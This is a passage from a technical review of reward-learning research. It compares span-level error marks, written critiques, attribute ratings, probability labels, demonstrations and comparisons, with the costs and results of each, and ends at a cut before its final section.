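Here wₖ is the weight of error type k, and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, where P(t) and P₀(t) are the probabilities that the current and starting models give to the word. Suppose a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence of the answer is relevant but false, so it gets a reward of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second is relevant and true, and gets 0.8. If nothing important is missing, the answer gets another 0.3 at the end. A reward model trained on overall preferences would return a single number, −0.35 in the paper's illustration, which doesn't show which sentence was false.

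For the comparison group, the same workers saw four answers to each question and judged all six pairs, which gave 14,981 comparisons excluding ties. On 200 test questions, workers found the policy trained on marked errors more complete than the preference-trained one in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. It also made fewer errors of the other two kinds. Overall quality was much closer, with workers rating it better on 61 questions (30.5%), worse on 49 (24.5%) and tied on the other 45%. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

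The preference comparisons may have been a weak baseline. The reward model trained on them predicted only 57.2% of held-out choices correctly, not far above chance. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that people find long answers hard to judge as a whole, and contrast it with the 70.9% accuracy of the missing-information model. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the missing-information model predicted comparisons derived from the corrections, not people's overall choices.

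Separate reward models also let the developer change the balance between rewards afterwards. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers almost 50% longer on average, and they got more facts right but contained more padding. Without a relevance reward, the policy copied large parts of the passages.

### What six minutes buys

Wu and colleagues write that their detailed feedback costs no more than preference comparisons. Both tasks took a worker about six minutes and paid $1.65 per question, so labeling the training questions cost roughly $4,700 with either method.

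This is a fair equal-cost test, but it doesn't show that marking an answer takes as long as making a comparison. Six minutes bought one marked and corrected answer, or six comparisons among four answers. Someone who wanted only one comparison per question would have paid less than 1.65 dollars, though more than a sixth of it, since the worker would still have had to read the passages. The workers in both groups also had a human-written answer to refer to, which takes about 15 minutes to write and isn't in the price. (The researchers say the marking shouldn't need one.)

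*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) timed both tasks on pairs of long answers to demanding questions about a document. Picking the better answer took 419 seconds on average. Marking liked and disliked passages in both answers, ticking reasons for each mark and then picking took 455 seconds, 9% more. Raters made about ten marks per pair, so each mark added less than four seconds. As with step labels, a careful rater has to look for the faults even when only picking the better answer.

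A coarse label can still take a lot of work, because the rater may have to read and weigh a lot of text before choosing it.

The equal-cost claim fails for short outputs. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) timed experienced annotators on summaries of a sentence or two. Comparing two summaries took 61.5 seconds, writing a comment on one took 182.5 and writing an ideal summary took 195.5. The comment took two minutes longer than the comparison, or three times as long. Adding two minutes to a seven-minute comparison would increase the time by less than 30%. The claim should also fail for headlines, one-line replies and most pictures, or wherever one of the two outputs is plainly worse. It should hold better as models take on longer work, provided raters can still find the faults.

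### Turning marks into comparisons

CH-Wang and colleagues gave the marked answers back to the model that had written them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had it rewrite the disliked passages one at a time. They counted each version as better than the one before, which turned 277 marked answers into 1,303 comparisons. They then trained the model directly on these comparisons, without training a reward model.

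Human judges compared the resulting models on 40 new prompts. The model trained on successive rewrites had an Elo rating of 1634, on the scale used for chess players, and the model trained on ordinary choices between two answers had 1465. With a gap of 169 points, the rewrite-trained model would be expected to win about 73% of comparisons, but the test was small, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points.

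The rating was still 1620 with only 277 of the rewrite pairs, so the extra comparisons weren't the main reason. A more likely explanation is that two sampled answers differ in dozens of ways, most of them irrelevant to the rater's choice, while a rewrite differs from the original mainly in a fault that someone pointed out. The method assumes that every rewrite is an improvement, but no rater checks this.

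### Learning from written comments

A written comment is the most detailed label of all, because the rater can name a fault that no list of categories anticipated and say how to fix it. The difficulty is that a comment isn't a number. The early solution, from Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, was to let a language model do the conversion:

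1. A model summarises a Reddit post, and a person writes a comment on the summary.
2. The model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes 20 revised summaries.
3. A program keeps the revision whose meaning is closest to the comment, as measured by a text-similarity model.
4. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 to produce the chosen revisions from the posts alone.

With 100 comments, evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. Because there were only 100 test posts, each figure had a standard error of about five points, or a 95% margin of about ten.

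A larger test did not reproduce the result. In 2022 the researchers had written the comments themselves, often spelling out what the summary should contain, and the human summaries were ones that Reddit users had attached to their own posts. The following year Scheurer and colleagues hired 31 annotators, who wrote 5,000 comments and much better reference summaries. With 100 comments, the fine-tuned model did worse than the off-the-shelf model that had written the first drafts. With 5,000, its summaries beat the new references 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on those references and 22.5% for the off-the-shelf model.

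Comparisons did better. The researchers trained a reward model on 5,000 of them and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the off-the-shelf model, which beat every fine-tuned model. At the measured speeds, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours of rater time and 5,000 comments about 250. However, generating 64 summaries takes more computation each time the system is used, so the methods weren't tested on quite equal terms. Applying the same selection to the comment-trained model raised its win rate to 50.8%, so that model had learned something from the comments that the comparisons didn't provide.

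Another of their tests suggests why the comments helped so little for what they cost. Evaluators preferred the revised summary to the original 63.9% of the time when the model had seen the comment and 59.4% of the time when the researchers had only told it to improve the summary, so most of the improvement came from making a second attempt.

### What has changed since

In Scheurer and colleagues' experiments, only models with 175 billion parameters could follow a comment reliably enough to be useful. When asked to remove particular words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model got it exactly right 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.2%. By 2025, CH-Wang and colleagues could rely on an 8-billion-parameter model to revise long answers. Comments have become more useful as models have become better at acting on them, without any change in what raters write.

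Training methods have improved too. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write a critique of each output and list the passages it praised or faulted. A reward model learns to do the same, and the policy gets +1 for each word in a praised passage, −1 for each word in a faulted one and 0 for every other word. On Scheurer and colleagues' posts, this method scored 0.291 for overlap with the human summaries, against 0.262 for training on a single overall score and 0.259 for the revise-and-fine-tune method. Overlap is a crude measure of a summary, but the ranking was similar on programming problems, where the average pass rates were 66.1%, 62.5% and 62.3%.

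Marking more words did not improve training. When labels covered about 70% of the words instead of 30%, the overlap score fell to 0.196 because many labels landed on words that made no difference. Results were also worse when GPT-4o marked passages without first explaining its reasons. The pass rate on programming problems was then 59.2%, lower than with a single score.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking gains. The model makes an attempt, reads a critique and tries again. One method trains the model to be more likely to produce its successful second attempts on the first try, without a critique. In the other, the model also learns to predict the critique.

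| Task | Before training | Trained on a score only | Learning from second attempts | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path in a grid or graph | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing, marked out of 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

In the first method, Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the *first* attempts from the reward for each second attempt. Reinforcement learning commonly compares an attempt with the average of its own group, but if critiques are so good that every second attempt succeeds, each one equals that average and the model learns nothing. With the first attempts as the baseline, if a quarter of them succeeded, each correct second attempt earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. This reward falls to zero only when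 the model no longer needs the critique.

Critiques helped most on puzzles the model nearly always failed, for the same reason that step labels help most on hard problems. Replacing the critiques with a bare statement of whether the previous answer was correct gave clearly worse results with the same method.

But the critic was a model with 235 billion parameters and the learner had 8 billion, so the critiques may have passed on much of the larger model's ability. A developer training the strongest model available has no stronger critic to use. The results also can't be used to estimate the cost of human critiques, since people wrote none of them.

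Models can already do some of the marking. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared people and models on tasks such as finding translation errors. It found only moderate agreement between them overall, but models can reach the level of agreement that screened crowd workers have with one another.

Other researchers skip the conversion to scores. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model on responses together with the feedback they received. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a model trained on whole critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. A mistaken comment can lead the model to replace a correct statement with a false one, while a mistaken comparison shifts a score only slightly. The risk is greater when the model is more accurate on the subject than the person commenting.

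### Scores for every word without detailed labels

A second experiment by Wu and colleagues complicates the case for paying raters to mark passages. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an existing program called Perspective to score toxicity. One policy received a single reward based on the finished text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the amount by which that sentence lowered the toxicity score. The most toxic of four samples per prompt scored 0.130 on average for the first policy and 0.081 for the second. Both policies used the same scorer and no rater had marked anything, so the whole gain came from giving a reward after each sentence instead of only at the end.

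Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, extends the idea to every word of an answer, using only overall preference labels. A reward model computes a number at each word, but ordinary training uses only the last one and leaves the rest as noise. Nikulkov adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + 0.1 × Σ (rₖ − rₖ₊₁)² + 0.01 × Σ (rₖ − r_final)²

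The first penalty pulls the score at each word, rₖ, towards the score at the next word, and the second pulls it towards the final score. Together they make rₖ an estimate of the final score given the answer so far, so a sudden drop marks the word that made the answer worse. When an answer listed the Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered over the later, correct numbers.

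When a 32-billion-parameter model was given only the first half of each answer, the method raised its accuracy at picking the preferred one from 60.1% to 88.9%. Its accuracy on full answers stayed at about 93.5%. The method works less well on small models. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached only 57.6% on half-answers.

Models trained on human step labels are still better at finding errors in mathematics. On ProcessBench, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nikulkov trained only on whether final answers were right scored 44.9, compared with 56.5 for the similar-sized model trained on PRM800K's human labels. The best step-labelled model in Nikulkov's comparison scored 78.3, though it is nine times as large. The method also did not improve the chatbot that Nikulkov trained with it. A judge model preferred its answers 33.7% of the time and an ordinary chatbot's 34.3%, although training used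 27% less memory in the least resource-intensive set-up. That experiment used the word-level scores to predict rewards during training, not as the rewards themselves, so it did not test whether they could replace human marks.

This raises the standard that marked passages have to meet to be worth buying. Wu and colleagues compared them with a single score at the end of the answer, and a developer can now spread that score over the words for free. But spreading a score adds no information about what raters think. If raters overlook a false date in a fluent answer, nothing in their choices will lower the score at the date, and if their overall choices are as hard to predict as those in Wu and colleagues' data, the score contains little information to spread. Marks are worth paying for when they make raters notice faults that an overall choice would miss, and on long answers they may add only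 a tenth to the cost.

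## Rating several attributes or giving one overall score

In the most direct test on image generators, scoring attributes separately made the reward model worse. One might have expected it to help, because a single score doesn't reveal which attribute the rater was judging. A picture meant to show a family of owls jumping around in a forest, for example, may be beautiful but show the owls sitting still. Another reason to expect a benefit is that marking errors in text gave slightly better answers than preference comparisons at the same price.

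### Collins et al.: generated images

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) used about 5,000 images that DALL-E and Stable Diffusion had generated from some 1,300 prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 on how satisfied they were with it for a given use, such as a phone background or a T-shirt. The researchers averaged the nine ratings and used a threshold to give each image a coarse label of good or bad.

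Their detailed reward model works in two stages. A small neural network first predicts up to 12 attributes. Eight concern the quality of the image (whether it is distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing or funny), and four concern whether it matches the objects, descriptions, actions and relations in the prompt. The second stage is a weighted sum:

overall score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₂a₁₂

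Each a is a predicted attribute, and training fits the weights w to people's overall judgments. The design is called a concept bottleneck because all information about the image has to pass through the named attributes. For comparison, a similar network predicted the overall judgment directly.

When both models were trained on the same number of images, the direct model was better at ranking good images above bad ones. Its advantage was even larger relative to cost, because the researchers assumed that each attribute label costs as much as an overall one.

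A likely reason the two-stage model did worse, despite having both the overall judgments and the attribute labels, is that its second stage predicts the overall score from the 12 attributes alone. If people like an image for its composition and none of the attributes captures composition, the second stage can't take it into account. A network that predicted the attributes alongside the overall score, instead of using them to predict it, wouldn't have this problem. So the experiment tests this way of using attribute labels as much as the labels themselves. Collins and colleagues also list the model's structure among the possible explanations.

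They also generated new images, scored them with the direct model and the 12-attribute model, and selected 194 pairs in which the two models gave different images the higher score. Three people judged which image they preferred in each pair, for 582 votes in all. The direct model's choice got 25.6% of the votes and the attribute model's choice got 24.9%, a gap of four votes. The other 49.5% were unsure. The direct model fit the earlier ratings better, but this didn't lead to better images. A tie still favours the single overall score, because it costs less to collect.

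### What the attributes cost

The assumption that the comparisons take equal time turned out to be wrong. The researchers timed people comparing the pairs, both overall and on each of the eight quality attributes. The last column below shows the time divided by the share of answers that weren't "unsure".

| Which image is … | Average time | Unsure | Time per definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| better overall | 52.7 s | 49.5% | 104 s |
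| more distorted | 56.1 s | 31.3% | 82 s |
| more photorealistic | 19.4 s | 37.5% | 31 s |
| brighter | 18.4 s | 43.6% | 33 s |
| more visually compelling | 16.2 s | 63.6% | 45 s |
| more captivating | 20.2 s | 62.5% | 54 s |
| more chaotic | 24.1 s | 73.9% | 92 s |
| more disturbing | 19.2 s | 83.2% | 114 s |
| funnier | 12.8 s | 98.6% | 15 min |

The eight attributes together take about 186 seconds to rate, or 3.5 times as long as the overall judgment. The assumption that every label takes the same time put them at eight times as long, so it overstated the time attribute labels need. The true time may be lower still, because raters did each attribute as a separate task and had to look at the images again each time. But faster attribute ratings wouldn't have reversed the result, since the direct model also did better per image.

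A quick answer can also be nearly worthless, as with the question about funniness. The attributes worth paying for are those on which the outputs differ, and these will change as generators improve. Once a generator stops distorting faces and hands, for example, raters asked about distortion will mostly answer "unsure".

### When the attributes are the right ones

To find out whether they had picked the wrong attributes, Collins and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they knew exactly which attributes mattered. They used an artificial target, a fixed decision tree that labelled each image good or bad by checking whether it was photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic.

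A two-stage model trained on those three attributes beat a model trained only on the good/bad labels. Adding the other quality attributes made little difference, so money spent on labeling them would have been wasted. A model trained only on attributes outside the tree did far worse than the direct model, even though it learned to rely on close substitutes, such as "captivating" for "visually compelling". The value of attribute labels therefore depends on whether the developer knows what people care about. An overall score doesn't require that knowledge, because raters apply their own standards, including ones that nobody has thought to list.

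The main weakness of both experiments is that all the attribute labels came from automated systems. PaLI, a model that answers questions about images, judged the quality attributes, and another system judged the match to the prompt. In the first experiment, these labels may have poorly reflected what people see. In the second, PaLI's answers also determined the target, so they were correct by construction. A difference in label accuracy, rather than the choice of attributes, could therefore explain part of the difference between the two results.

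For *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) did pay people to label attributes. Trained annotators judged 48,000 images on graded scales, such as one from "very clear" to "completely blurry". The researchers then converted the grades into answers to 61 yes/no questions per image, about 3 million answers in total. They trained a model to answer the questions and combined its answers in a weighted sum, as Collins and colleagues did.

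VisionReward agreed with people's overall preferences 81.7% of the time on a test set called HPDv2. HPSv2, a reward model trained on overall preferences by the group that built that test set, reached 83.3%. On a test set that Xu and colleagues built, VisionReward reached 59.5% and HPSv2 55.6%. The budgets weren't matched, so these results don't settle which kind of label is the better use of a budget, but they show that a two-stage model with human attribute labels can be competitive. The second stage also needs few overall judgments, since accuracy on HPDv2 was already 77.6% with 200 preference comparisons to set the weights and stopped improving at about 4,000.

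Better attribute predictions don't always lead to better overall predictions, however. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a two-stage reward model for text with ten attributes and bought only the attribute labels that they expected to teach it most. It learned the attributes faster than with randomly chosen labels but predicted overall preferences no better. (GPT-4o supplied the labels here too.)

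### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

In one comparison on text, the same people gave both kinds of label. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), at the chipmaker NVIDIA, used about 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. At least three raters judged most pairs. They first rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they chose the better answer, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why.

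The researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on different parts of these data and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better one is known.

| Labels used in training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| All five ratings | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness rating first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |
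| Written reasons ending in a choice | 88.1 |

Helpfulness is in effect an overall score, so the first two rows compare five ratings with one. The other four ratings added no measurable benefit. Overall ratings and preferences worked about equally well once the researchers accounted for the strength of each preference by multiplying the usual Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3. For example, if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 for "slightly better" and 0.94 for "much better", so training adjusts the model more when the preference is clear.

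Combining the two gave the best result, and exaggerating the effect of the second round of training raised it further, to 94.1. Combining them probably helped because the two labels aren't quite redundant. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record such differences, while a comparison can't show whether both answers are bad.

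A model trained in the same format to output only the choice scored higher, at 90.0, so learning to write the explanation first made the choices worse.

These results don't compare the two kinds of feedback at equal cost. Each rater gave ten ratings before stating a preference, and may have chosen more carefully as a result. No one measured how good the preferences would have been without the ratings, or how long each part took. The differences are also small, and RewardBench, the test used to measure them, soon lost much of its value. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models were scoring above 95% on it and that formatting gave away some of its answers. For this next dataset, the NVIDIA team released 40,476 pairs with overall preferences and reasons of one or two sentences, but without the five ratings.

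### Taking the attributes from raters' comments

The same team then returned to attributes and let the raters choose them. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from paragraph-long comments that up to three raters had written on each HelpSteer3 answer. A language model turned every comment into yes/no verdicts, such as "code readability: no", and had to quote the words that supported each one. The researchers kept a verdict only if all the raters had raised nearly the same attribute. This cut 1.2 million verdicts to about 100,000, and merging duplicates left 33,000, covering 1,414 attributes. A looser rule, which left 95,000, and a stricter one, which left 11,000, both gave worse reward models.

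The resulting model takes an answer and the name of an attribute and predicts yes or no. The researchers compared it with models trained on other labels for the same prompts and answers. RM-Bench and JudgeBench are newer and harder tests than RewardBench. In a "hard" RM-Bench pair, the *worse* answer is longer or more elaborately formatted.

| Labels used in training | RM-Bench | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | JudgeBench |
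|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preferences | 78.5 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| One yes/no verdict on helpfulness | 79.9 | 85.3 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Attributes from comments | 83.6 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 76.3 |

All of the gain over preferences on RM-Bench comes from pairs in which the better answer has no advantage in style. A model trained on overall preferences seems to learn that long, well-formatted answers tend to win. Because this error is systematic, buying more of the same preferences may not remove it. Asking about a particular attribute, such as accuracy, directs the model away from this error. This may be the best argument for attribute labels as policies improve, since a more capable policy will be better at finding and exploiting such weaknesses in its reward model.

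The comparison flatters the attributes somewhat. At test time, the researchers told the model which attribute suited each type of question. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, it scored 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench. Better-chosen preferences can also close much of the gap: a model trained only on the roughly 8,000 multilingual pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4 on RM-Bench, though just 69.4 on JudgeBench. And the prompts and answers were the same, but the rater time was not. A paragraph on each answer must take much longer to write than a sentence or two on a pair, and the researchers then discarded more than nine-tenths of the verdicts. (Another way to choose attributes is to have experts write separate criteria for each prompt.)

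A model trained only on overall preferences can also judge individual attributes nearly as well as one trained on attribute labels. On 487 pairs in which only one answer satisfied a named attribute, such as clarity or lack of repetition, the attribute-trained model chose correctly 91.6% of the time and the preference-trained model 89.5%.

### Probabilities instead of a single class

When a question has only one right answer, raters can also give several numbers by estimating how likely each possible answer is. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, 2022) tried this on 1,000 small, mostly ambiguous pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes such as frog, truck and automobile. Each rater named the most likely class and its probability, could do the same for a second class, and ticked any classes they thought were impossible. If a rater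 gave truck 70% and automobile 20%, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the classes the rater hadn't ruled out.

An earlier project asked about 51 people per picture to name one class each, and used the shares of the vote as probabilities. The new labels, built from the probabilities given by about six raters per picture, trained image classifiers that were about as good. The average prediction loss was 1.28 with the new labels and 1.29 with the earlier ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

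However, raters took a median of 32 seconds to give a set of probabilities, while a vote took only 1.8 seconds. Six raters therefore spent 192 seconds on a picture, while 51 voters spent about 92. The new method needed far fewer people but about twice as much total time, and the researchers found no clear advantage once they counted that time.

A simpler version might use raters' time better. When the researchers used only the two most likely classes and split the probability equally between them, the loss was 1.30. They estimate that six raters would need 77 seconds for this, less time than the 51 voters would need, but the estimate assumes that each of the five parts of the original task took the same time.

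Asking raters for probabilities makes most sense when suitable raters are scarce, as in medicine, or when they share the same doubt. If every rater thinks a picture is 51% likely to be a frog and 49% likely to be a bird, they will all vote "frog", and more votes will only make the label look more certain. A single rater who states probabilities would reveal the doubt.

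## Demonstrations, comparisons and ratings in simulated control tasks

Most of the experiments so far fixed the kind of label in advance, but the best kind can change as a model learns. Simulated robots are convenient for studying this because the researcher writes the true reward function, which scores everything the robot does, and hides it from the learner. A program that knows the function acts as the rater, so the researcher can measure how much closer each label brings the learner to the true function.

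With robots, people can also give other kinds of labels, such as demonstrations of a task or corrections made by pushing the robot's arm onto a better path.

### What each label rules out

Suppose a robot can cross a room by eight routes, and the learner is considering eight reward functions, each ranking a different route highest. If the person makes no mistakes, one demonstration identifies the right function, because only one of the eight ranks the demonstrated route highest. After a comparison of two routes, every function that scores the chosen route higher remains possible. A well-chosen pair rules out about half of the remaining functions, so the learner needs at least three comparisons to narrow eight functions to one.

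A correction usually falls in between. Like a comparison, it shows that the new route is better than the robot's own. If the person picked the best of many possible pushes, the correction also rules out the functions that favour a different push. A rating leaves only the functions that would give the route roughly that score. On a ten-point scale, this could rule out more functions than a comparison does, but the learner has to know how the person uses the scale.

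Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every such label as a choice from a set of options:

P(the person chooses c) = e^(β r(c)) / Σ e^(β r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward for the behaviour that option c stands for, and the sum is over all the options the person had. In a comparison there are two options, while in a demonstration the options are all the routes the person could have taken. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and mistakes become rarer as β grows. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

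The options a person is choosing between aren't always obvious. People tend to reward or punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so Jeon and colleagues treat a thumbs down as a choice of the expected route over the actual one. A learner that treats ratings as absolute scores could therefore misinterpret them as the robot improves and people come to expect more.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

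Jeon and colleagues tested active selection between demonstrations and comparisons on eight grids of 25 × 25 coloured cells, four for learning and four for testing. The hidden reward function had one weight each for the red, green and blue in a cell's colour. Three learners each got ten error-free labels. One could ask only for demonstrations, one only for comparisons, and one for either. Before each label, the learner chose the question that would rule out the most reward functions.

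On average across 50 hidden reward functions, demonstrations quickly narrowed the set of possible reward functions, then stopped helping. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually narrowed the set further. The learner that could ask for either started with demonstrations and then switched to comparisons. It reached a better estimate than demonstrations alone could give, with fewer labels than comparisons alone needed.

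Demonstrations stop helping because they show only the best route. Once all the remaining reward functions give the same best route between any two available points, the learner can predict every demonstration and learns nothing from another one. The functions may still rate worse routes differently. For example, if a person walks around a rug, stepping on it could be slightly bad or terrible. Asking the person to compare a short route over the rug with a very long detour can show which it is, and this matters in a new room where the only way around is long.

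The selection rule slightly favoured demonstrations, because it judged them by their average result and comparisons by their worst. A bigger limitation is that every label counted the same, however much time or effort it would take. In the room with eight routes, a demonstration is worth three comparisons. If guiding the robot takes a minute and a comparison takes ten seconds, comparisons provide more information per minute from the start. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes comparisons as a low-effort way to teach a robot, since the person only picks one of the options the robot generates, whereas asking for more demonstrations puts the burden on the person.

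Jeon and colleagues note that costs would be easy to add to their rule. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) includes such a rule, which weighs how much the robot is expected to learn from a demonstration or a preference against the cost of asking for it.

Roboticists were already using demonstrations first. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used them for a rough first estimate and comparisons to refine it, since good demonstrations are hard to get and yes/no answers alone teach slowly. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, proved that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. The learner can choose its comparisons in the light of the demonstrations, whereas a demonstration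 that the learner doesn't choose is the same whenever it comes. The theorem takes both kinds of label as given, so it doesn't show that the demonstrations were worth buying. (Language model developers use the same order when they fine-tune on human-written answers before collecting comparisons.)

### When demonstrations are unreliable

The order can reverse if people make mistakes. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that even when β is the same for every kind of label, demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only if β is high, and less informative if it is low. In a toy problem in their appendix, the switch comes at about β = 1.

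A simplified version of that problem shows why. Suppose the learner wants to know whether a person likes walking on the rug. If they do, the route straight across is worth 2, a wide detour is worth −2, ten routes that clip the edge are worth 0.5 each, and ten that just miss it are worth −0.5 each. If they don't, the signs are reversed. At β = 1, a demonstrator takes one of the two extreme routes only 25% of the time. The other twenty routes reveal little about the person's taste, so a demonstration provides about 0.34 bits of information on average. A comparison of the two extreme routes provides 0.87 bits because the person can't choose one of the less informative routes.

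At β = 5, the demonstrator takes an extreme route more than 99% of the time, so this advantage disappears. In a room with many features, a demonstration can also reveal what the person thinks of several of them at once, while a comparison about the rug is wasted if the rug doesn't matter.

The contrast is sharper when some kinds of label are more reliable than others. In one simulation, Ghosal and colleagues set β to 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, in which the person halts the robot partway. If two options differ by 1 in reward, a person with β = 0.1 picks the better one about 52% of the time, and a person with β = 10 almost always does. A learner given these values can request comparisons instead of starting with demonstrations. A learner that used β = 1 for all three types chose worse questions and learned less.

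In another simulation, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so demonstrations were the most reliable, but the learner assumed 10 for all three. It still correctly requested mainly demonstrations, but it treated them as more reliable than they were. Underestimating these values is safer than overestimating them, because overestimating makes the learner fit its reward function to people's mistakes.

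Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave demonstrations by steering a marker across a coloured grid with the arrow keys. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if they didn't press a key. When comparing routes, they had unlimited time and saw how many steps each route spent on each colour. Estimating β from a person's labels for known reward functions significantly improved learning from demonstrations and from a mix of demonstrations and comparisons chosen by the learner, but not from comparisons alone. The study supports measuring reliability before choosing which kind of label to collect, but it doesn't show which kind is more reliable in general, because the researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard.

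People can often judge a performance they couldn't give. So as robots and other models take on harder tasks, demonstrations will probably become unreliable before comparisons do, which is a reason to switch to comparisons earlier. Even if both become equally unreliable, the result for equal β suggests that comparisons may keep an advantage, as long as the learner can find pairs that differ sharply.

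A demonstration can also be reliable in some respects and not in others. Someone carrying a knife across a kitchen may avoid the hot stove every time but forget to keep the blade away from people. Merker and colleagues have the robot sort a task's features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes the third hardly matters. It then asks the person to compare options that differ in the neglected features and to concentrate on those features. In simulation, correcting the robot's starting beliefs improved on standard active selection by up to 30.8% when there were few comparisons. In a user study, the corrected beliefs and the instructions each helped, and they helped more together.

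### Six kinds of label in ten environments

These gridworlds are small enough for a program to check every candidate reward function. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, used larger tasks and trained neural networks as reward models. In six of their ten environments, a simulated body learns to run, walk, hop or swim. One of the others has a robot arm, and three have a car in traffic. They cut recordings of agents at various stages of training into clips of up to 50 steps and simulated six kinds of label.

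| Label | What the simulated rater did | What the reward model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scored a clip from 1 to 10 by its total reward | To predict the score |
| Comparison | Picked the clip with more reward, skipping near-ties | To prefer that clip |
| Demonstration | Ran expert agents and kept the best result | To prefer it to random behaviour |
| Correction | Paired a clip with an expert's better attempt from the same start | To prefer the expert's attempt |
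| Description | Gave the average reward for a group of similar moments | To predict that reward |
| Descriptive preference | Picked the better of two such groups | To prefer that group |

With error-free labels, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best policies, though demonstrations did best for the swimmer. In three environments, some kinds of label produced policies that performed as well as the experts. For the swimmer and a four-legged "ant", the policies performed well below those trained on the true reward.

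Metz and colleagues used 10,000 examples of each kind of label. This did not equalize rater effort, because a person would need far longer to give 10,000 demonstrations than 10,000 comparisons. Descriptions also had an advantage because each one gave the exact reward for a single typical moment, which no human rater could supply directly, whereas a rating covered up to 50 steps and the model had to infer which ones mattered.

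Demonstrations were at a disadvantage because the reward model was trained only to rank each one above a sample of random behaviour. Each demonstration therefore counted as one easy comparison instead of ruling out every reward function that favours some other route, so the results don't contradict the gridworld finding that demonstrations are best early on. When the researchers cut the number of labels, comparisons got relatively little worse, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. That test may be unfair to ratings and descriptions, because the researchers had used the full dataset to set the rating scale and the groups for descriptions.

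To simulate mistakes, the researchers added random noise to the rewards used to generate the labels. This mostly reversed comparisons between clips of similar quality. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded positions and movements. Noise affected descriptions the least, while reward models trained on ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward function. Moderate noise sometimes produced a better policy, especially with corrections, perhaps because it made the reward model rely less on tiny differences between clips.

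A reward model's agreement with the true reward function poorly predicted how well the resulting policy performed. Reward models learned from demonstrations matched the true function badly, yet the simulated humanoid trained with them came close to expert performance. This weakens the case for judging labels only by how many reward functions they rule out.

Averaging the scores of the six reward models, one for each kind of feedback, matched the best single kind for a running "cheetah" but did no better than the average single kind for a two-legged walker. In preliminary tests, combinations that left out corrections did better, so adding another kind of label can make the result worse as well as use up part of the budget.

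### What a full set of comparisons can show

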